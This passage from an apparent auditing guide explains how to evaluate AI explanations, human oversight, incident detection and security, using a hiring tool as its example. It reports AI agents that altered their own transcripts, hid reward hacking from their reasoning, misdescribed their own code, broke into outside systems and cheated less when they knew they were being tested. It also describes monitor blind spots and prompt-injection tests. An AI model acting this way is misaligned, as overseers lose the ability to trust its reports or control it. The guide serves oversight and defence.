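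In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a well-known dataset on criminal defendants, and tried combining the two tools. Some combinations were substantially better at exposing the bias. A vendor that knew which combination the auditor planned to use might be able to evade it too, so auditors have reason to run their own attribution tests and keep the settings to themselves.

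All of this shows what a dishonest vendor could do, and none of it is evidence that vendors commonly do it.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. An auditor can read it without special tools, and it can reveal a plan that the final output doesn't. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, studied "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. It reports that a second model that read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini could catch reward hacking far more effectively than one that saw only actions and outputs. The second model could do this even if it was weaker than o3-mini.

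After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post on the investigation, Henry (2026) points out that the monitoring wasn't running at the time.

The same investigation showed that this kind of evidence can be unreliable. The outside researchers relied largely on about 1,300 transcripts, and Henry quotes their finding that agents had looked into ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR, one of the investigating groups, found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been altered in places. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. An auditor should therefore ask whether the vendor stores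 the record somewhere the model cannot write to.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe written reasoning as a promising but imperfect and fragile source of evidence. They ask frontier developers to consider how their own decisions might damage it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) provides an unusually concrete example.

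### Google's training run

Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model could therefore avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

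Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the same batch would contain 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. This is only a rough illustration, because the 26% refers to suspicious features, not confirmed shortcuts. But an auditor who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem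 was shrinking when it had probably grown.

In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the penalized run. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The penalized model's reasoning was still of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa cited the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

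Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. A model may also need to write less as it improves. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

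An explanation that a model writes after finishing a task deserves even less trust. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. The model's descriptions of its work were so convincing that peralice at first thought the grading program had wrongly marked some runs as cheating. peralice then found that the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its descriptions. The auditor of the hiring tool faces the same risk if a language model writes the explanation for a low rank after the ranking is done.

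### Findings from activations

A model's activations could reveal what its written reasoning leaves out, because they exist whether or not the model writes anything down. The probes in the previous section each look for one thing, such as a lie, but newer tools try to describe an activation in ordinary language.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the researchers use this indirect score because they don't know what an activation encodes and so can't check the text directly.

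Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers found cases in which the model apparently recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors that used the method did better than those that didn't, and could succeed even without the model's training data, which the winning team in the hidden-objective game had.

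But the training explicitly rewards text only for letting the second copy rebuild the activation, not for being faithful. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this matters on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method normally begins with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. When the researchers substituted entirely implausible guesses, the finished tool rebuilt activations nearly as accurately as before, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Text can evidently carry information between the two copies while misleading a human reader. The tool was somewhat resistant to milder changes, such as irrelevant statements in the guesses.

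A vendor that reports only a good reconstruction score has not shown that its explanations are faithful. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring the tools that generate such explanations, warns that they can "confabulate", or produce incorrect explanations, and has asked for reliable tests that are hard to game.

### What Anthropic thinks the tools can support

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team has moved toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

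Lindsey reports more progress on translating activations into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, and the team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, often to find out what drove the model to act as it did. Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That judgment is fairly credible, since Anthropic has invested heavily in them and would benefit from presenting them as more dependable.

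Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) described the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which they could measure progress. In a passage Henry quotes, they wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. Incidents like the Hugging Face breach involve this kind of behavior.

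In an audit, a finding from a model's activations can justify examining the model more closely or support other evidence about why it behaved as it did. If the tools find nothing, the auditor can't conclude that nothing is there. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring techniques in general, many of which are new and have poorly understood limits.

### What to disclose with an explanation

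An auditor can't judge an explanation without knowing how the vendor produced it. The vendor should provide:

- **The method:** the tool and its version, and whether it examined the deployed model or a simpler imitation. For an imitation, the vendor should state how often the two agree on new cases.
- **Its settings:** for attribution, the baseline, the data behind it and the number of samples. For written reasoning, whether the auditor is reading the full text or a summary.
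- **Tests of faithfulness:** what the vendor tried, on how many cases, and how often the explanation turned out to be wrong.
- **Known failures:** the kinds of case in which the method misleads, including any that the vendor found and couldn't fix.
- **Training on written reasoning:** whether any stage of training rewarded or penalized it, deliberately or by accident, and how the vendor checked. Google's case suggests that a developer may have to search its training records before it can answer.

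The simplest test of faithfulness is to change the supposed cause. If the hiring tool attributes low ranks to a missing certificate, the auditor can add the certificate to a random sample of those CVs and see whether they rise. The auditor should also change things the explanation doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name, and check that the rank doesn't change.

The vendor could also plant a known cause, such as by training a copy of the tool to mark down graduates of one university, and the auditor could see whether the explanations identify it. For written reasoning, testers can put a hint in the prompt and, when the model uses it, check whether the reasoning mentions it. They can also alter a step in the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend much on that step.

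These tests can catch unfaithful explanations, but an explanation that passes may still be unfaithful. The tests still matter because, as Goyal and colleagues put it, research on manipulated audits has shown that auditors should test the faithfulness of audit evidence itself.

### Explanations or behavioral tests

A vendor might reasonably object that an auditor who can test the product doesn't need explanations. The fairwashing experiment supports this objection. The rule list made the model look much fairer than it was, but anyone who had the model's decisions could have calculated the 13-point gap without reading the rules. Requiring explanations also gives vendors a reason to produce ones that sound good, and some vendors that rent their models couldn't supply much more than that.

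However, tests can't show a rejected applicant what went wrong, and they are becoming less reliable for frontier models that recognize them. On one task, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work. If it holds up, the auditor also needs reasoning and activations recorded during ordinary use.

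For the hiring tool, behavioral tests should come first, and no conclusion about fairness should depend on an explanation alone. The vendor should still have to disclose how it generates explanations if the employer's reviewers or rejected applicants will see them. The evidence on human oversight covers whether reviewers act sensibly on what they read. The case for requiring records of written reasoning is much stronger for frontier models that act on their own, because a test may not reproduce the conditions in which they misbehave.

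When a test contradicts an explanation, the auditor should base the finding on what the system did and report the false explanation as a separate defect, because an applicant may have relied on it and spent months earning a certificate that had no effect on the tool's output.

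## Evidence of human oversight

An explanation on a reviewer's screen helps only if the reviewer acts sensibly on it. The hiring-tool vendor's claim that a person reviews each rejection implies that a particular person understands the tool's output and notices when it is wrong. It also implies that this person has enough time, the authority to disagree, and a working way to reverse the decision or stop the tool. If any of these is missing, the review gives applicants little protection.

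Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 14 doesn't set how long a reviewer should have for each case. Its strictest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

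Point 2(e) of Annex IV to the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. A provider can write this assessment before anyone has reviewed a case, so the auditor needs other evidence that the measures work, much of it from the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, oversight can fail even with a well-designed review screen if an employer gives one reviewer 1,000 cases a day.

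| Part of the claim | Evidence from the vendor | Evidence from the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer understands the output | Screen designs, instructions and training material | Who the reviewers are, and their scores on tests after training |
| The reviewer notices errors | Alert thresholds, and results of tests with planted errors | Logs of reviews and overrides, with a sample that an expert has checked again |
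| The reviewer has time | Time stamps from the software | Caseloads, shift lengths and targets |
| The reviewer has authority | Account settings that show who can override | Written procedures, and interviews with people who have overridden the tool |
| Someone can reverse a decision or stop the tool | Results of stop tests | Records of drills and of reversed decisions |
| Someone finds the failures that reviewers miss | Error rates of automated monitors, and dates of past incidents | Complaints and incident reports |

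Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), divides the paperwork similarly in its non-binding guide to Article 14. The provider documents the interface and the stop mechanism, while the deployer documents its procedures and how much the system may do without approval. AESIA also recommends checking what people learned from their training, which an attendance list doesn't show.

### A reviewer who overrides 4% of recommendations

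Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom deserved an interview. A reviewer overrides 40 of the recommendations, but only 10 of those overrides correct an error, so the reviewer misses the other 40 errors. The 4% override rate still suggests an active reviewer, since someone who approved everything would have a rate of zero.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
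| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | **40** | **960** | **1,000** |

The reviewer caught 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%, whereas 40 overrides picked at random would have caught about two. The other 30 overrides replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, so the employer ended up with 70 wrong decisions instead of 50. The employer might still accept 30 wasted interviews to avoid rejecting 10 good applicants. But the vendor can't claim that human review catches most of the tool's mistakes.

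*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the general point that a test of reviewers must measure two things together: whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. To do this for the hiring tool, the auditor needs four records:

- **The tool's recommendation and the final decision in each case.** AESIA recommends logging both. On their own, they reveal only the 4% override rate.
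- **The correct answer for a random sample of cases.** An expert should decide it without seeing what the tool or the reviewer chose. The sample must include accepted recommendations, because that is where the 40 missed errors are.
- **The reviewer's own judgment before seeing the recommendation, at least for some cases.** *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes measuring automation bias by counting correct first judgments that people abandon after wrong advice. Without the first judgment, the auditor can't tell whether the tool misled the reviewer or the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone.
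- **The time spent on each case.** If the reviewer got through all 1,000 in an eight-hour day, the average was less than 29 seconds.

The sample of accepted recommendations has to be fairly large. If the expert checks 100 of the 960, they will find about four errors. The total number of missed errors could then be anywhere from about 10 to 95, so the reviewer could have caught half of the errors or only a tenth of them.

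Experts may also disagree about which applicants deserved an interview. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) points out that some of the things oversight is meant to protect, such as fairness, have no clear correct answer to test against. The auditor can narrow the question to whether an applicant met the job's written requirements.

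Planted errors avoid much of this difficulty because the auditor knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. AESIA suggests that vendors build in a "forced error" mode, which produces some wrong outputs, for deployers to use before launch and in training. AESIA would restrict the mode to test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause a real mistake. Reviewers who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual, so auditors should compare a good score with a sample of live decisions.

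### Experiments on over-reliance

Experiments confirm that people sometimes follow bad automated advice, but how often varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. This is a good reason to inspect the reviewer's screen. If accepting a rejection takes one click and overriding it requires a written justification, the employer should expect fewer corrections.

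People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, and some then received a recommendation that contradicted it. The researchers counted a switch to an incorrect recommendation as automation bias, and found rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The 30 mistaken overrides in the example above are also rejections of correct advice. The experiment did not cover another form of over-reliance, in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it.

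Professionals doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them work in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the advice. Thirteen studies are too few to settle this, and a recruiter with 1,000 cases to clear may also have little incentive to check.

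Two popular reasons given for poor oversight, time pressure and inadequate AI explanations, also have limited support. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which time pressure increased reviewers' reliance on the machine and another in which it reduced it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Teams given explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

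An auditor can't apply a rate of over-reliance from the literature to the hiring tool. Short review times and awkward override screens justify testing the employer's own reviewers, but they don't show what the result will be.

### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green argued in a 2021 paper on government algorithms, cited by Langer and colleagues, that people are generally unable to do what such rules expect of them, and that the rules then make it look acceptable to use a faulty algorithm without fixing it. The hiring-tool vendor could sell a tool that rejects good applicants, point to the human review when customers worry about this, and blame the reviewer when an applicant complains. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who similarly complains that too many people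 see human oversight as a "panacea".

Langer and colleagues' paper suggests requiring evidence of performance in response. They contrast two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor using a checklist would confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has told the reviewers about over-reliance. An auditor using an empirical test would watch reviewers work for a set period and measure how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. Checklists take few resources, but an organization can pass one without effective oversight. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organization justifies it afterwards.

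Measuring human oversight takes people with training in psychology or user research, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues worry about the burden on small businesses and suggest using an empirical test where the result of a checklist isn't clear enough.

A planted-error test seems a reasonable minimum for a tool that affects people's jobs. Fifty planted errors, spread across several reviewers, would be enough to distinguish a team that catches 20% of errors from one that catches 80%. But the test answers Green's objection only if a bad result has consequences, such as suspending the tool until the problem is fixed. The vendor should also have to report how often the tool makes errors without human review, so that it can't use the reviewers to excuse a poor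 product.

### Stop tests

The vendor should provide a dated record of each stop test, because a screenshot of a stop button doesn't show that the button works. The record should include the version tested, who triggered the stop, how long the system kept acting afterward, and what happened to unfinished work. If a hiring tool sends rejection emails in batches, for example, the button might stop the ranking while the mail server keeps sending queued emails. The test should therefore continue until every queued email has been sent or canceled.

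An applicant who receives a mistaken rejection may accept another job before anyone corrects it, so a delay between the decision and the rejection email may protect applicants better than a stop button. AESIA prefers human approval before each action in high-risk uses, because a review afterwards may come too late to reverse the harm.

AESIA also recommends that every system have a means of immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy, and mentions a separate plan for restoring the work that the system supports. The auditor should ask for that plan too, because managers who have no other way to process 1,000 applications will be reluctant to deactivate the system.

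### Error rates of automated monitors

When a system produces more output than people can read, vendors use automated monitors to select what a person should review. A monitor can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and adjusting the alert threshold to reduce one error tends to increase the other. An auditor needs both error rates at the threshold in use, the number of test cases behind them, and the share of the system's activity that the monitor covers. The auditor also needs to know whether the monitor can block an action or only report it afterwards.

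In September 2026, Anthropic published a test of several monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably. The cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and those in an autonomous mode of Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. Newer monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 but caught the other two.

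Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failures, but three incidents are a very small sample. A monitor that catches 37% of such incidents would have about a 5% chance of catching all three. The company also chose the monitors and ran the test after it knew what had happened. An auditor should ask for results on incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen.

A system can produce more alerts than people can review. Anthropic's first scan for further incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. A vendor that says people review its alerts should state how many alerts there are and how many a person opens.

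### Action logs and permission records for agents

A person can compare each of the hiring tool's recommendations with the CV. An AI agent, which carries out a task through a series of actions, may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor and step in when something looks wrong, and people who set objectives and review overall performance. The last arrangement handles large volumes best, but harm to an individual is discovered late. It also requires a record of the system's actions, not just its predictions.

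The action log should record each command or message the agent sent, the response, the time, and any human approval. If an agent entered a system it had no right to use while researching a report on medical spending, the finished report could look normal, and only the log would show the unauthorized access.

The auditor also needs permission records to judge whether an action was authorized. These should show which systems and data the agent could reach at the time, who granted the access and when it changed. Written permissions may differ from the real ones, so the auditor should compare what the agent was told with what the network allowed. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor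 its testing partner knew this until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI took to notice incidents

How quickly a vendor finds and reports an incident is a good test of its oversight, because it depends on logs, monitors and staff working together. In 2026, two of the leading AI companies took months to find some of their incidents.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs one case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards on public models breached a statistics portal run by the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In another case, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to July 18,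 and *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) gives the date the company told the police. The table also includes the cybersecurity exercises at Anthropic.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in a cybersecurity exercise | January | August | By September 9 |
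| Three other incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises | The earliest in April | July 24 | July 27, with one of the three organizations still to be reached on July 30 |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Anthropic model and the false tip | July 18 | More than two months later | October 7 |

Most of the delay in detecting Anthropic's three exercise incidents came before anyone reviewed the transcripts. The company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and identified all three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest incident had been in its records for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first two organizations it contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so a vendor can't rely on victims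 to report them.

The January incident took longer because Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. The company found them while gathering material for METR's external review.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare incident internally, after a review of billions of agent runs, and another 29 days to email the agency. That was a long time to leave a government agency unaware of a security flaw in its server, even though OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

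These delays don't show how quickly either company would detect a failure in a product used by customers, because all the incidents happened in testing or internal use, and at least some of the models ran without their normal safeguards and monitoring. The known delays may also understate the problem, because the table omits incidents that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and calls their real-world impact minimal. A vendor could have found these cases late and still oversee more serious failures well, but an auditor would want separate figures for each level of severity.

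An auditor should ask when each incident began, when a monitor or employee first flagged it, when someone confirmed it, and when the affected party read the warning. OpenAI sent its email about the Medicare portal to an address for security tips from the public, and the agency didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A vendor whose agents can reach other organizations' systems should also show that it knows whom to contact at those organizations.

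## Cybersecurity information

Accurate rankings and attentive reviewers protect applicants only if nobody can tamper with the hiring tool. An intruder on the vendor's servers could edit the scores, a supplier could deliver a corrupted component, and an applicant could hide instructions in a CV. A recital of the EU AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, says that attackers can target the training data, the trained model, the system's other digital assets, and the computers it runs on.

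The vendor must therefore secure three things: its infrastructure and the model weights stored there, its supply chain of software and data, and the running system when it reads hostile input. An auditor can conclude little about one from evidence about another, because an attacker needs only one way in. In the earlier email example, the attacker didn't need to enter the vendor's network, so even a flawless test of that network would not have revealed the problem. In its study of how to protect model weights, the research organization RAND (2024) similarly concluded that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't compensate for a gap in another.

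| Evidence | Infrastructure and weights | Supply chain | Running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which outsiders and insiders the defenses should stop | Which suppliers could damage the product, and how | Who can put text in front of the model, and what they might gain |
| Access controls | Who can copy the weights, edit scores or delete logs | Who can add a component or change the training data | What the model can open, change or send |
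| Inventory | Every place that holds a copy of the weights | Every library, model, dataset and outside service, with its version and supplier | Every source of input, such as CVs, web pages and emails |
| Tests | Penetration-test reports | Scans of components, and checks of training data for tampering | Tests with malicious instructions hidden in data |
| Open vulnerabilities | Number, severity and age, with repair times | Known flaws in components, including those only the supplier can repair | Attacks that still work |
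| Incident logs | Intrusions and attempts to copy weights | Compromised suppliers and corrupted updates | Hostile inputs that got through, and what happened next |

The auditor should start with the threat model, which is the vendor's account of likely attackers, because the other evidence can only be judged against it. For example, a lock that would stop a curious employee may not stop a criminal gang.

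### What the EU rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorized outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against tampering with the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

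The documentation duty is much less detailed. Point 2(h) of Annex IV to the EU AI Act requires the "cybersecurity measures put in place" without further detail, so a provider could arguably satisfy it by listing the security products it has bought. Other points in the annex are more useful to an auditor. Point 1(c) covers the versions of relevant software and firmware. Point 2(g) requires signed test reports and extends to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so the reports should include security tests under Article 15. According to GUBERNA, a Belgian institute for company directors, the file must also contain the findings of a cybersecurity risk assessment, which are the closest thing in the file to a threat model. GUBERNA says these findings must include the system's exposure to attack and how far each measure reduces the risk.

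Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how well it resists attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to help the people writing the technical standards.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more detailed rules, which frontier developers can voluntarily follow to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Developers that sign must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their defenses should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.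 Its definition of insiders includes AI models, which seems reasonable now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

The Code then lists specific measures. For example, developers should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, check at least every six months who has access to them, and look for signs of tampering in training data. Developers may replace most of these measures but must explain how each replacement achieves the same purpose. They include the explanation in a report for the EU's AI Office, along with any available reports from outside security reviews.

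An independent auditor can use this report as a ready-made source of information if the developer agrees to share it. The auditor can look for two gaps. The Code calls for outside security reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer probably decides whether it is. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. Thieves would gain little from such a model, but its developer may still hold customers' data worth stealing.

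### Component inventories

An inventory of software components is often called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. For the hiring tool, it should cover the language model, the program that extracts text from CVs, the open-source libraries, the training data, the cloud host, and the email service. It should also name contractors who can log in.

Vendors can easily leave something out, so the auditor should test the inventory in both directions. The auditor can pick ten components from the live server and look for them in the inventory to find omissions, then pick ten inventory entries and look for them on the server to find any that are out of date. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends a similar check in which the auditor compares the vendor's list of models with the logs of training jobs and with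 the systems that put models into service.

Even a complete inventory doesn't show that the components are safe. A matching hash can prove that a model file hasn't changed since the vendor downloaded it, but somebody may have poisoned the model before then. The auditor therefore needs to know where each important component came from and what the vendor checked before using it.

Contractors belong in the inventory because their access can undermine good security elsewhere. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an article on frontier companies' defenses, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. An unauthorized group used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the same day that Anthropic released the model to selected users only.

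### Penetration tests and repair times

In a penetration test, the vendor authorizes specialists to try to break into its computers. Vendors sometimes send an auditor only a letter confirming that a test took place. A usable report gives the test dates, the systems in and out of scope, the access the testers started with, the time they had, every finding with its severity, and the results of retests after fixes.

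The testers' starting access matters most. Testers who start outside the network with no password can learn a lot about the outer defenses but little about what a disgruntled engineer could do. RAND's description of a demanding test includes a well-funded, elite outside team, access to the system's design and code, and attempted attacks from an insider's position. If a small team working from outside finds nothing in a week, the auditor can conclude only that the vendor isn't an easy target.

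Average repair times can also mislead, because they leave out flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Suppose the vendor found 100 serious flaws last year. It repaired 80 of them in an average of 10 days, and the other 20 have been open for an average of 120 days so far. The vendor can truthfully report an average repair time of 10 days, but with the open flaws included, the average exposure is already 32 days and still rising. An auditor should ask for each flaw's severity, the date the vendor learned of it and the date of repair, if any. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines also have the auditor pick recent cases and trace them through repair tickets, patch logs and approvals.

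Outsiders often find flaws that the vendor's own testers miss, so the auditor should check that outsiders have a way to report them. A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for companies that develop or operate AI systems. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) explains that the standard requires these companies to publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities. Developers must test a system before release, and the organizations that operate it must test it again before deployment. A major update counts as a new release, so it needs new tests.

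The standard isn't a legal requirement, but Woolslayer expects it to influence regulators, audits and public purchasing. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells vulnerability reporting and AI red-teaming services, and so has an interest in the standard's success. The requirements are still sensible, and they closely follow the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is also meant for organizations that plan to buy AI services, so an employer could use it to decide what to ask the hiring-tool vendor.

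### Tests with instructions hidden in data

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as a CV. The UK code lists it among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. Standard security scanners look for flaws in code, but a model can follow hidden instructions even if the surrounding code is correct. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines accordingly state that standard tools can't replace adversarial testing of the model.

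The auditor needs the same kind of record as for harmful-behavior red-teaming, with a few additions. The record should show where the testers placed the instructions, because a tool that ignores them in a CV may follow them in a web page or an email. The tests should also cover images and languages other than English if the tool accepts them. For each attempt, the record should include the requested action, whether the model tried to comply and whether anything stopped it.

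Suppose testers attack the hiring tool 200 times, trying to make it email an applicant's file to an outsider. The model attempts to send the file in 12 of these attacks, and the software's permission checks block 11 of the 12. The vendor might report only that 0.5% of attacks succeeded. The auditor also needs to know that the model attempted to send the file in 6% of attacks, because this shows how heavily the product depends on the permission checks. If an employer later asks for wider permissions, the success rate could rise toward 6% without any change to the model.

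### What existing certificates attest

Vendors often answer security questions with a certificate, which can save an auditor weeks of work. But the four documents below cover different things, and none certifies that a product will withstand attack.

| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | An accounting firm's report on a service company's controls | A certificate for a system of managing information security | A certificate for a system of managing AI | The Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls for AI, with guidance for auditors |
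| Scope | Security, plus availability, confidentiality, privacy or accurate processing if the vendor chooses | The parts of the organization named on the certificate | The AI activities named on the certificate, including risk and impact assessment | Ordinary and AI-specific security, matched to the company's role in the supply chain |
| Period covered | Type I: a single date. Type II: usually 3 to 12 months | Usually valid for three years, with yearly checks | Usually valid for three years, with yearly checks | None by itself; it calls for an independent assessment at least once a year |
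| Were controls tested in operation? | Type I: no. Type II: yes, and the report lists the tests and failures | Yes, by sampling, but the certificate doesn't give the results | Yes, by sampling, but the certificate doesn't give the results | Only if somebody carries out an assessment; the guidelines include sampling of records |

A SOC 2 Type II report is usually the most informative of these, because the auditor can read the individual results. For example, the hiring-tool vendor may promise to cancel employees' passwords within a day of their leaving. The report might show that the accountants checked 25 departures and found three late cancellations. The accountants could still give a favorable overall opinion, so the auditor should read the list of failures as well.

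An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that the vendor has a recognized process for finding and managing security risks. The auditor should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the vendor adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to AI. A vendor could earn this certificate by assessing risks carefully and assigning clear responsibilities, and still sell a model that follows instructions in a CV.

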